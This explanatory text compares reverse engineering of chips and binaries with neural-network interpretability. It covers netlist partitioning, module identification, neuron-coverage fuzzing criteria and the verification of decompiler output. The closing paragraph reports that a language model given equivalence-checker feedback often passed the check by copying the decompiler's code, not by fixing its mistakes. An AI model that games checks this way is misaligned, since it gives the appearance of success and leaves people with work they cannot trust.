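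| | Binary | Netlist | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest part | Instruction | Gate or flip-flop | Neuron |
| Order of work | One instruction after another | All gates at once | One layer after another |
| Inputs to each part | A few | A few | Hundreds or thousands |
| Values | Bytes | 0 or 1 | Numbers with many decimal places |

An analyst who has only the chip must first recover the netlist. This usually means dissolving the package in acid, removing the chip's layers one at a time, photographing each under an electron microscope, and using software to trace the wires and transistors. A speck of dust can hide a connection, yet almost all published methods for analyzing netlists assume that the netlist has no errors. Interpretability researchers have an easier start because they have the exact value of every weight.

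In a survey of the field, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond*, divide the analysis of a netlist into four steps:

1. Partitioning sorts the gates and flip-flops into groups.
2. Module identification works out what each group does, such as adding two numbers.
3. Algorithmic recovery combines the modules into a description of what the chip computes over time.
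4. Sensemaking asks what that computation is for.

### Grouping flip-flops into registers

A register on a chip is a row of flip-flops that store one number. Albartus and colleagues wrote DANA, a tool that finds registers using only a record of which flip-flops feed which, without using what any gate computes.

Suppose a small chip has 12 flip-flops. Four of them (*a*) load a number from the input pins, four (*s*) store the sum of *a* and *b*, and four (*b*) keep a copy of the last sum. The netlist doesn't contain these letters, but it does contain the information below. An enable signal is a wire that tells a flip-flop whether to take a new value at the next tick.

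| Flip-flops | Enable signal | Flip-flops that feed them |
|---|---|---|
| *a*0 to *a*3 | Wire 1 | None |
| *b*0 to *b*3 | Wire 1 | One of the *s* flip-flops each |
| *s*0 to *s*3 | Wire 2 | Some or all of the *a* and *b* flip-flops |

Grouping by enable signal gives one group of eight (*a* and *b*) and one group of four (*s*). DANA can then compare neighbors to split the group of eight into two registers of four, because the *s* group feeds every *b* flip-flop but no *a* flip-flop. Comparing neighbors first would have failed, because *s*0 depends only on *a*0 and *b*0, whereas *s*3 depends on all eight *a* and *b* flip-flops. Once the *a* and *b* flip-flops are grouped, all the *s* flip-flops have the same neighboring groups.

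DANA has nine rules of this sort. It applies them in pairs, combines the resulting groupings by vote, and repeats the process from the winning grouping until nothing changes. The vote favors groups of at least eight flip-flops, because most data moves through wide registers. On a chip this small, DANA might therefore leave *a* and *b* together unless the analyst specified an expected register size of four bits. Similarly, in a circuit for DES, an old encryption standard, DANA merged a 56-bit key register and two 32-bit data registers into one 120-bit group, and separated them only when given the expected sizes.

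Albartus and colleagues converted nine designs into gates in two ways each and tested DANA on the resulting 18 netlists. They scored it by normalized mutual information, which is 1 if DANA's groups match the designers' registers exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. DANA scored at least 0.90 on 13 netlists, and its lowest score was 0.67. When they gave DANA the expected register sizes, its lowest score was 0.87.

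The groups can be useful even before anyone studies the gates. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, has more than 20,000 flip-flops, and its documentation mentions AES-256 encryption. Albartus and colleagues found a 256-bit register that fed both itself and a 128-bit register, which did not feed back into it. An encryption key and the data it scrambles should be connected this way, so they guessed that the two registers held the key and the data, and the chip's specification confirmed it.

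DANA relies on a power-saving method that chip designers often use, however. They switch off the clock to registers that are not in use, so the flip-flops in a register share a clock signal. Xu and Pagliarini (2026), in *Layout and Dataflow Analysis*, synthesized the same nine designs again with a different set of standard gates. DANA's average score was 0.86 with the power-saving method and 0.56 without it. Their own tool also uses each flip-flop's position on the chip, since design software tends to place the bits of a register close together. It scored 0.95 with the method and 0.65 without it.

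### Guessing a module and proving the guess

After grouping, an analyst can compare parts of the netlist with a library of standard modules. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, start with pieces that have at most six inputs. One is the carry in binary addition. Each column adds two bits, *a* and *b*, and a carry *c* from the column to its right, and it produces a new carry if at least two of the three are 1. A chip could compute this in either of these ways:

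$$(a \land b) \lor (b \land c) \lor (a \land c) \qquad\qquad (a \land b) \lor (c \land (a \oplus b))$$

Here ∧ is AND, ∨ is OR and ⊕ is XOR. The formulas use different gates but give the same output for all eight combinations of inputs. A tool that compares outputs will recognize the carry in both forms, whereas one that compares the arrangement of gates could miss one of them. A chain of such pieces, each passing its carry to the next, is probably an adder.

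Larger modules have too many inputs for the tool to try every combination, so it uses a solver, as analysts do when they check simplified code against an obfuscated original. Many circuits also have control wires that change what they do. For an unknown circuit *C* and a library module *M*, the question for the solver is whether

$$\exists Y\;\forall X:\; C(X,Y) = M(X)$$

*X* stands for the data inputs and *Y* for the control wires. The question is whether some setting of the control wires makes *C* agree with *M* on every possible input. Subramanyan and colleagues used this method on a design for the 8051, a small processor, and found a circuit that adds, subtracts, rotates or negates eight-bit numbers depending on its control wires.

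Reverse engineers can find counters in a chip by first looking for a wiring pattern. When a four-bit counter goes from 0111 to 1000, its top bit flips because all the lower bits are 1. Each flip-flop in a counter stores one bit, so it must depend on itself and on every lower flip-flop. Other circuits can have the same wiring, so a solver then checks that each bit flips exactly when it should. The search for the pattern can be fairly loose because the solver will reject wrong matches.

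In eight test designs, the algorithms identified the function of 45% to 93% of the gates. In a much larger design of over 375,000 elements, they covered 68% of the gates that remained after simplification.

Analysts can now do much of this in HAL, a free program. In *HAL*, Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues (2025) hope it will become for netlists what IDA and Ghidra are for binaries. It includes DANA and uses a solver to confirm arithmetic modules. It also recovers the order of the bits in a register, which the netlist usually doesn't record. HAL can infer this order from an adder, because the adder's lowest input bits can affect nearly every output bit, while its highest input bits can affect only the highest output bits. HAL then copies this order to the registers connected to the adder.

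### From modules to a description

A list of adders and registers doesn't explain what a chip does, just as a list of functions doesn't explain a program. The analyst also has to find out when each module acts. On most chips, a control circuit called a state machine determines the timing by moving between states such as "wait", "load" and "add". Tools can recover these states and the moves between them, but few researchers have combined that information with what they recover about the arithmetic modules.

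Karadağ and colleagues describe a project in which analysts simulated a chip on real inputs and traced the results by hand. The analysts then combined ordinary simulation with symbolic execution to produce a Python program that behaves like the circuit. The survey found no automated methods for sensemaking, only experts working by hand.

The survey covers 187 peer-reviewed papers on recovering and analyzing netlists. The papers came with only 30 published artifacts (tools, images or data). Karadağ and colleagues spent at least six hours on any artifact before giving up on it, and they could reproduce the key results of only seven papers. Most failures came from missing test data or scoring tools, so they don't show that the results were wrong. Karadağ and colleagues couldn't reproduce DANA's key results, but when Xu and Pagliarini ran it on their own netlists, its average was close to the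 original.

The survey also found no method that goes from a netlist to a finished description without human help. Each tool tends to rely on perfect results from the previous step. Some methods for identifying modules, for example, start from a netlist that somebody has already divided correctly.

Language models have since closed part of this gap for small designs. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes LOCA, a system that turns netlists into readable chip-design code. For each group of related flip-flops, LOCA collects all the gates that determine their next values and gives those gates to a separate agent to rewrite. A formal checker must prove every rewrite equivalent to the original gates. Other agents then join the pieces, and the checker tests the result against the whole netlist.

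A proof of equivalence was not enough to count as success, because a gate-by-gate copy of the netlist would pass. Efe and colleagues therefore also measured compression:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{AND, OR, XOR and NOT operators in the answer}}{\text{AND, OR, XOR and NOT operators in the netlist}}$$

A copy scores 0, while code that replaces dozens of gates with `count + 1` scores close to 1. An answer had to be equivalent and score above 0.6. LOCA achieved this at least once for 17 of 21 combinations of language model and design, compared with 6 when a model received the whole netlist in a single prompt.

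How Efe and colleagues cut the netlist mattered more than the size of the pieces. When they used standard algorithms that find tightly connected clusters in a graph, no run succeeded, even with a proof for every piece. Such a cluster can contain half of one function and half of another, so an agent has no coherent function to rewrite.

LOCA also needs a netlist without errors. The largest design its final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and it succeeded on that design in one of four attempts. Modern chips can have billions of transistors.

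### A processor studied like a brain

The researchers discussed so far knew a great deal about how people design chips. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked how much someone could learn about a chip with the methods of neuroscience instead. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of an Atari game console. Another team had reconstructed the chip's 3,510 transistors from photographs. The simulation provided the state of every transistor at every moment, far more than anyone can record from a brain.

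In one experiment, they damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on. Each time, they started *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* and checked whether each game drew its first picture.

| Result of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

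(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

No transistor in the processor is specific to one game, though someone who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some of the 186 were "*Donkey Kong* transistors". They belong to general-purpose parts such as adders. Suppose the damage makes one carry in an adder always 1. A game will fail only if, before showing its first picture, it does a sum in which that carry should have been 0 and the wrong answer matters. Whether this happens depends on the numbers the game adds.

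Each result in the table is still a correct causal statement, for example that a particular game doesn't start when a particular transistor is stuck on. The mistake is to infer the transistor's function from that result. Researchers who ablate part of a network can make the same mistake if they call an attention head a "translation head" because translation fails without it.

The other methods also found real patterns that explained little. A few transistors were much more active after pixels of a certain brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they examined had no direct role in setting brightness. Labeling a neuron by the inputs that activate it can mislead in the same way. Jonas and Kording also approximated the activity of all the transistors as a sum of six patterns, which is loosely what a sparse autoencoder does with activations. Some patterns matched the processor's clock,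 and one matched the signal for reading or writing memory. Those matches were correct, but they gave hardly any insight into how the processor carries out a program.

One objection is that the games were a poor choice of task. Starting a game uses much of the processor at once, and the test recorded only whether a picture appeared. Jonas and Kording concede that they could have learned more from the damage if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They used games partly because biologists can't make a brain do only one kind of computation.

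This concession matters for neural networks because interpretability researchers can choose their inputs. Comparing two prompts that differ only in the name of a landmark isolates a much smaller part of a model's computation than running *Donkey Kong* isolates of a processor's. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against removing parts of a model and measuring a broad test score than against careful activation patching. Even with a well-chosen task, though, researchers who find that a part matters have to do more work to learn what it computes.

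Jonas and Kording also write that a better theory would have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for them. Subramanyan and colleagues did that with the 8051. The neuroscience methods had no library of likely parts and no way to prove a guess, so their failure doesn't mean that a processor is too complicated to understand from its wiring.

### Trying the steps on a network

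Partitioning is the first step that is hard to apply to neural networks. DANA can group flip-flops by comparing their neighbors because each flip-flop connects to only some of the others. In an ordinary transformer, all the neurons in an MLP layer share one residual stream, so they have the same neighbors, and DANA's rules would put the whole layer in one group. A transformer also has no enable signals that could split the group. A researcher could ignore weak connections, but would then have to choose a cutoff, and Albartus and colleagues designed DANA to avoid asking users for thresholds like that. The rules would make more sense in the weight-sparse models that Gao's team trained, where most weights are exactly zero.

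Albartus and colleagues could also score DANA against the names that designers had given their registers, but a trained network has no such names to check a grouping against. Experience with LOCA suggests that a grouping can look reasonable as a graph and still not help explain anything.

Clocked registers also let chip analysts study each block of logic between them separately, because whatever happened before the last clock tick can affect the future only through the bits now in the flip-flops. Researchers can similarly split a transformer at the residual stream and study one layer at a time. But a chip's flip-flops are grouped into registers that each hold something definite, such as a key, while the residual stream may hold many overlapping features.

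The lack of discrete signals in neural networks affects module identification most. A gate that receives a slightly weak 1 still outputs a full 0 or 1, so small errors disappear at every step and two circuits either match exactly or don't. In a neural network, small errors carry over to the next step. If part of a network adds two numbers but its result is 1% too large, a researcher might reasonably call it an adder. Ten such parts in a row would be about 10% off, and none of them could be proved exactly equivalent to an adder. Researchers therefore have to decide how much error to accept, and over what range of inputs. The verifiers that Hadad and colleagues used can guarantee that the error stays within such limits, but only for small networks.

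Neural networks also have no library of standard components to match against. Chips contain standard adders and counters because designers and their software reuse them. The closest thing to a standard component in language models is the induction head, which researchers identify by a score on repeated random tokens, so a head can fit the description to a greater or lesser degree.

The last two steps, algorithmic recovery and sensemaking, are the least developed for chips, so interpretability researchers have little to borrow. To recover an algorithm from a chip, an analyst follows stored values from one clock tick to the next. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the loop that generates one token after another. For sensemaking, a chip analyst can usually start from a data sheet, as Albartus and colleagues did when they looked for AES-256 in OpenTitan. No data sheet lists the algorithms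 a language model has learned, so a researcher often has to discover that a computation exists before asking what it is for.

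## Fuzzing and coverage

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. The analyst doesn't have to understand the program, so security researchers use fuzzing to find vulnerabilities in programs that are too large to read. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches, and since 2017 researchers have tried to do something similar with neural networks.

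### The fuzzing loop

*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, traces the modern approach to a fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which works like this:

1. AFL picks an input from a queue. At first the queue holds only a few examples that the user supplied.
2. It mutates the input. According to *WEIZZ* (2019), the mutations include flipping bits, adding or subtracting small numbers, and inserting values such as 0 and −1.
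3. It runs the program on the result. Extra instructions at the program's branches record each step from one basic block to another.
4. If the program crashes, AFL saves the input as proof of a bug.
5. If the run took a branch that no earlier run had taken, AFL adds the input to the queue. As *FairFuzz* (2017) explains, it does the same if the run took a familiar branch a new number of times. It discards other inputs and starts again.

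The last step makes a great difference. Suppose a program crashes only on inputs that begin with `BUG!`, and checks one character at a time:

```c
if (in[0] == 'B')
    if (in[1] == 'U')
        if (in[2] == 'G')
            if (in[3] == '!')
                crash();
```

A byte has 256 possible values, so a random four-byte input triggers the crash about once in 4.3 billion tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the right input one byte at a time. If it changes one random byte per try, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the first byte right. An input with the correct first byte reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer adds it to the queue. If the fuzzer always mutates its newest find, it needs about 4,100 tries to trigger the crash. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) points out that a fuzzer that looks only for crashes can't detect this partial progress. Coverage doesn't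 help if the program compares all four bytes in a single instruction.

An unreached branch is a definite gap in the testing, because code that has not run has not been tested. A crash is an unambiguous failure, which anyone can reproduce by running the program on the saved input. But code can run without crashing and still be wrong. If the shop program charged the wrong delivery fee, a fuzzer would not detect the error.

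### Neuron coverage

Ordinary code coverage says almost nothing about a dense network, which has no branches to miss. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, gave ten random inputs to each of 15 networks, and every line of the networks' Python code ran. They proposed counting neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test input:

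$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{\text{number of neurons } n \text{ with } \max_{x \in T} a_n(x) > t}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

Here *T* is the set of test inputs and $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron *n* on input *x*. This is the calculation for four neurons and three inputs:

| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
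| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the inputs cover A and B, so coverage is 50%. It is 75% with a threshold of 0 and 25% with a threshold of 0.75. The threshold also determines which inputs a fuzzer would keep. After trying input 1, it would keep input 2 at a threshold of 0.5, because input 2 adds B. At a threshold of 0, it would discard input 2, because input 1 had already covered A, B and C. It would also discard input 2 at 0.75, because that input activates none of them above the threshold.

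With a threshold of 0.75, the ten random inputs covered less than 34% of the neurons in every network that Pei and colleagues tested, and at most 1.5% in three large image classifiers. They took this as evidence that neuron coverage measures something that code coverage misses. They also found that two images of the same handwritten digit activated an average of 74 neurons in common, compared with 46 for images of different digits. So covering more neurons tends to require more varied inputs.

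### Disagreement instead of a crash

A network almost never crashes. It gives an answer for any input, so somebody has to decide whether the answer is wrong. Pei and colleagues avoided having to judge each answer by testing several networks trained for the same task and looking for inputs on which they disagreed. If two self-driving systems steer left and a third steers right, at least one of them is probably making a mistake.

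DeepXplore starts with an input *x* that all the networks put in the same class *c*. It picks one network *j* to turn against the others and a neuron *n* that no test has covered yet, and then changes *x* to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2\, a_n(x)$$

$F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network *k* assigns to class *c*. The first two terms push network *j* away from the other networks' answer, and the third raises the activation of the uncovered neuron. AFL finds useful changes by trial and error, whereas DeepXplore uses gradients to calculate how each pixel affects the total. In this respect a network is easier to search than a program. DeepXplore keeps the inputs plausible by restricting the changes, for example to making a whole image lighter or darker.

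DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network from 2,000 starting inputs. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a road scene but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. DeepXplore's tests covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples.

These results show that the search worked, but not how much coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues tested this separately on handwritten digits by switching the coverage term off. With the term on, the generated images differed more from the originals in all three runs, but DeepXplore found 10–14% fewer disagreements. The researchers considered this worthwhile because many disagreements can come from one fault.

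Disagreement between networks is also weaker evidence than a crash. It doesn't show which network is wrong, and it doesn't reveal mistakes that all the networks share. A tester needs at least two networks that do the same task.

### Finer criteria

Other researchers soon proposed stricter ways to count. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first four criteria in this table, and *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapted the fifth from a standard for safety-critical aviation software.

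| Criterion | What the tests have to reach |
|---|---|
| *k*-multisection | Each of *k* equal sections of the range a neuron showed in training |
| Boundary | Values above or below that range |
| Strong activation | Values above that range |
| Top-*k* | Each neuron being among the *k* most active in its layer |
| Sign-sign | Each case where one neuron's change of sign, with the rest of its layer unchanged, flips the sign of a neuron in the next layer |

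If neuron A in the earlier example ranged from 0 to 1 in training and *k* is 4, one of the three inputs falls in the top section and two fall in the bottom section, so together they cover two of the four sections. *TensorFuzz* (2018) applied the whole fuzzing loop to neural networks.

One reason for stricter criteria was that plain neuron coverage is easy to complete. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports finding further errors after coverage had reached 100%. Supporters' main evidence for coverage criteria was that adding adversarial examples to a test set tended to raise its coverage. This suggested that coverage and faults are correlated, but critics soon challenged the inference.

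### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argued that the earlier successes came from searching for adversarial examples, not from high coverage. The finer criteria divide a network's possible activations into an enormous number of regions. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these regions but very few natural inputs. A search designed to fool the network will therefore find failures whether or not it aims at new regions. They also found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural inputs in it that the network got wrong.

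In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger experiment. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards a more even spread of activation across neurons, which raises coverage. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks. They then compared coverage with three qualities of each set, using both attack methods and four thresholds.

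| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images the network gets wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over the network's possible answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

As Harel-Canada and colleagues increased the weight on coverage from zero to its maximum, the share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35% on average. They also showed how a search can raise coverage without testing more. Images of the digit 8 activated more neurons than images of most other digits, and when the researchers raised coverage by about 40% on a balanced set of digits, the network classified 45% of the images as 8s. They also found that many driving scenes generated by DeepXplore and a related tool had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles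 as the correct answer.

Their clearest objection applies even if every neuron detects only one thing. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture with both covers both neurons, so a search for more coverage gains nothing by trying a stop sign on an empty road.

Two other studies reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its title. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on inputs generated by a coverage-guided fuzzer. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the networks did not improve as coverage rose, and the fuzzer was less effective than an ordinary gradient-based attack.

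### The defenders' replies

Some defenders of coverage object to how critics count faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) argues that counting wrong answers is highly misleading, because many usually have the same cause, and proposes grouping them into distinct faults. This is a fair objection to measuring test quality by the fall from 65% to 35%, since a set with fewer failures could still expose more faults, but it applies equally to the early studies that supported coverage.

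Others say the critics tested the wrong criteria. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) concedes that Li and colleagues may be right about DeepGauge, and measures which combinations of values occur in one set of natural inputs but not in another. *NPC* (2022) follows paths of neurons that matter for a decision, and reports that adding misclassified inputs to a test set raised coverage in most cases. That alone is modest evidence, because correctly classified inputs might raise coverage too.

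Harel-Canada and colleagues argue that neuron coverage is a poor goal for generating tests, but they don't claim it is useless. They also note that code coverage has a mixed record, citing a 2014 study that found it was not strongly correlated with how well tests find bugs in ordinary software. Fuzzers can still do well because they use coverage to decide what to try next and rely on crashes to identify bugs.

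### Why somebody has to choose a threshold

A branch in a program is covered if the processor runs it. A neural network computes every neuron on every input, so a tester has to decide how active a neuron must be to count as covered. A neuron just below that threshold still affects the output, so it has been tested to some extent, while one just above it may behave differently when it is twice as active.

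Zero looks like a natural place for the line. *testing DNN*, a set of lecture slides, writes a network out as a program in which the only `if` concerning a neuron's value is the one inside each ReLU, which asks whether a number is above zero. But this makes coverage too easy. Harel-Canada and colleagues scaled each layer's activations to between 0 and 1 and measured coverage on their original sets of 100 images, before any attack:

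| Threshold | Average coverage over eight networks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% |
| 0.2 | 22.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% |

The same images seem to test most of each network or almost none of it. Nothing in a network determines which figure is right.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) tried to do without a threshold in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. Their criterion, NLC, measures how widely the activations in a layer vary and how they vary together. For a single neuron, this is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

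Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a coverage score based on variance can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues' remedy was to ignore tests that lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the tester runs the tests with 5 and −5 first, the score rises from 25 to 62.5 and all four tests count. In the other order, it stays at 100. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that the order could lower coverage by up to 10.42%.

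NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Counting branches avoids all these problems because a program has a fixed list of branches and a run can only add to the number reached. Neuron coverage gets the same properties by using a threshold, but the choice of threshold is arbitrary.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage may only show that the tests exercise features the network learned in training. If the training data lacked something important, the network may have no neuron for it, and the tests can reach full coverage without testing it, however well the thresholds are chosen. Code coverage has the same weakness, since tests can cover every line of a program even if the programmer forgot to write a necessary check.

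### Coverage in language models

Most of this work concerned image classifiers. *LeCov* (2024) introduced an early set of coverage criteria for language models, based on attention, neurons and the model's uncertainty, and reports useful results from applying them to choose and generate tests. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, still lists the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

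Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on transformers from BERT to a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. They counted the outputs of attention layers as neurons, along with MLP neurons. They left out criteria that track large combinations of neurons because the computation required grows exponentially.

Coverage measured variety fairly well. More widely spread inputs gave higher coverage in 26 of 33 cases, and a better balance of categories did so in 30 of 33. Coverage was nearly useless for detecting errors. Altered texts that caused mistakes added only 0.32% more coverage than altered texts that did not, so coverage mostly rose with new text of any kind. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more failures (the paper gives both 3.35% and 4.56%). The newest model tested dates from 2023, so the figures may not hold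 for current ones.

Researchers have also begun to define coverage over learned features. *RACC* (2026) extracts safety-related concepts from a language model's activations and measures which concepts and combinations of concepts a set of harmful prompts reaches. Its design rules require that harmless prompts add nothing to coverage and that prompts that cause harmful behavior count for more. This addresses the weakness that Ren and colleagues found, because a prompt no longer raises coverage just by being new. However, the criterion can only cover concepts that researchers thought to extract.

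*Less is Enough* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to find what a dataset lacks and generate data to fill the gaps. A feature counts as covered if its activation exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold probably matters less than it does for most neurons, because most features are exactly zero on any given input, so the line between active and inactive is clearer. The paper proves that its measure of feature coverage is exact, but only because it defines coverage by those same features. Another autoencoder trained on the same model would have different features, and a dataset that covers all of the first autoencoder's features could miss some of the second's.

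## Testing decompilers and testing replacement models

A wrong decompilation usually runs without crashing. It can compile, read well and give the right answers until someone tries an input on which its output differs from the binary's. A wrong explanation of a neural network can go unnoticed in the same way. Toolmakers have several ways to look for such differences in decompiled code, and interpretability researchers use looser versions of these methods.

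### One wrong type

Suppose the source of a program contains this function:

```c
int too_big(unsigned int n) { return n > 100; }
```

An `unsigned` variable can't be negative. If a decompiler mistakes `n` for an ordinary signed number, its output looks almost the same:

```c
int FUN_1000(int n) { return n > 100; }
```

Both versions return 0 for 7 and 1 for 5,000, and they agree on every number up to 2,147,483,647. But 0xFFFFFFFF is 4,294,967,295 when read as an unsigned number and −1 when read as a signed one, so the original returns 1 and the decompiled version returns 0.

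Toolmakers can recompile the decompiled code and run it on test inputs with known outputs, but this will miss the error if all the tests use small values. They can also run the original and recompiled programs on many generated inputs and compare the results. Half of all 32-bit inputs expose this error, so testing with random values would reveal it almost immediately.

Toolmakers can generate the test programs too. *dewolf* (2022) describes testing the decompiler of that name with Csmith, which generates random C programs. The developers decompiled functions, recompiled the output and compared its behavior with the original's. This exposed several bugs in number conversions and type recovery that they would otherwise have missed. They could test only very simple functions, without calls, global variables or data structures.

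### Identical bytes

A stricter check requires the recompiled code to match the binary byte for byte. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, describe a system for which such a match is called "perfect decompilation". This check would catch the error in `too_big`, because desktop processors have separate instructions for signed and unsigned comparisons. The recompiled function would contain the byte 9F where the original has 97.

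A decompilation is correct if it compiles to the same bytes as the original binary, but it can also be correct when the bytes differ, because the analyst may have used another version of the compiler or the compiler may have chosen different registers. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) describes a system in which one language model writes many candidate decompilations and another picks the one whose machine code seems closest to the binary's. On a set of optimized, stripped functions, 83.9% of the chosen candidates passed their tests and 70.9% matched the binary exactly.

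A readable decompilation can easily be wrong. In one example, the original function splits a number into two factors that are as close together as possible, so it turns 12 into 4 and 3. The decompilation model LLM4Decompile produced a tidy version that left out the check that the factors multiply to the right number. This version also turns 12 into 4 and 3, but it turns 10 into 3 and 3 instead of 5 and 2.

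*DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses exact matching as part of a proof that decompiled code behaves like the original assembly. Its decompiler handles only code from CompCert, a compiler that other researchers have proved correct with a proof checker. At one stage, for example, the decompiler guesses what the code looked like before the compiler's last step, then runs that step on its guess. If the result is exactly the original assembly, CompCert's correctness theorem guarantees that the guess behaves the same way. Other stages use other proofs, and the decompiler returns nothing if any stage fails.

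DeCompCert succeeded on all 3,173 test cases when given the correct input and output types for every function, and on 82.4% of 3,164 test cases without them. The guarantee is very strong, but few programs are compiled with CompCert.

### How often the tests are wrong

*Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026) measured how much ordinary tests miss. Hu and colleagues compiled 120 functions in eight ways each and had a language model repair Ghidra's decompilations until the code passed ten supplied tests. They then used symbolic execution to look for remaining differences from the original, and ran both programs on each input this found to confirm the difference. For `too_big`, the original returns 1 when *n*, read as an unsigned number, is above 100, and the faulty version returns 0 when *n*, read as a signed number, is at most 100. A solver looks for bits that meet both conditions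 and finds, for example, 0xFFFFFFFF.

Of the decompilations that passed all ten tests, 4.5% behaved differently from the binary. Random testing found differences in only 2.4%. In one case, the original function rejects any request that goes past the end of a buffer. The decompiled version adds the request's starting position and length and compares the sum with the buffer's size. With a position of 1 and a length of 4,294,967,295, the 32-bit sum wraps around to 0, so the decompiled version accepts the request. An analyst looking for security holes in the decompiled version would report one that the real program doesn't have.

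The 4.5% is a minimum because the search had limited time and memory. It also applies to decompilations that a language model had already repaired. For unrepaired output, *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which Ghidra decompiled 4,515 of about 93,000 functions incorrectly. That research also uncovered 17 new decompiler bugs. Many decompilations can't be tested in the ordinary way because they don't compile. According to another study the paper cites, 30–50% of the output from Hex-Rays' decompiler could be recompiled, compared with less than 6% for other decompilers.

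### Faultless

An analyst who opens one function from a large program often can't compile it, because the definitions it depends on are missing. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) describes an equivalence checker for this situation. The checker uses symbolic execution to test whether two C functions return the same results, change memory in the same way and make equivalent calls. It handles loops by induction. If two loops start in the same state, and one pass through each keeps their states the same, their states will match after any number of passes.

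Dramko and colleagues tested Faultless on pairs of an original function and its ordinary decompilation, which should be equivalent. It proved 51.4% of the pairs equivalent for unoptimized code and 43–45% for optimized code. They examined 30 of the pairs it could not prove equivalent. Seventeen failed because of software bugs, problems with the data or other gaps in the implementation, and nine because of limits of the method. In the other four, the decompiler had made a mistake, so Faultless correctly rejected them.

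On another set of functions, Faultless agreed with unit tests 87.2% of the time, not counting crashes. It wrongly classified five pairs as equivalent, mostly because it missed changes to memory inside loops.

Faultless also deliberately ignores some differences. It treats a function that prints "a" and then "b" as equivalent to one that prints them in the opposite order. Where possible, it also treats integers as having no fixed number of bits, because decompilers often choose a slightly wrong integer type without doing any harm, and a strict checker would reject all of that output. But with this setting, the two versions of `too_big` are equivalent, so Faultless would accept the error.

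When the researchers gave Faultless's feedback to GPT-5.5 and let it try again, the share of its decompilations that Faultless could match to the ordinary decompiler's output rose from 73.5% to 92.1%. The share it could match to the original source rose only from 55.9% to 58.2%. GPT-5.5 fixed some real mistakes, but it often passed the check by copying the decompiler's ugly code, such as by changing `root->left` back to `*(long *)(a1 + 8)`.

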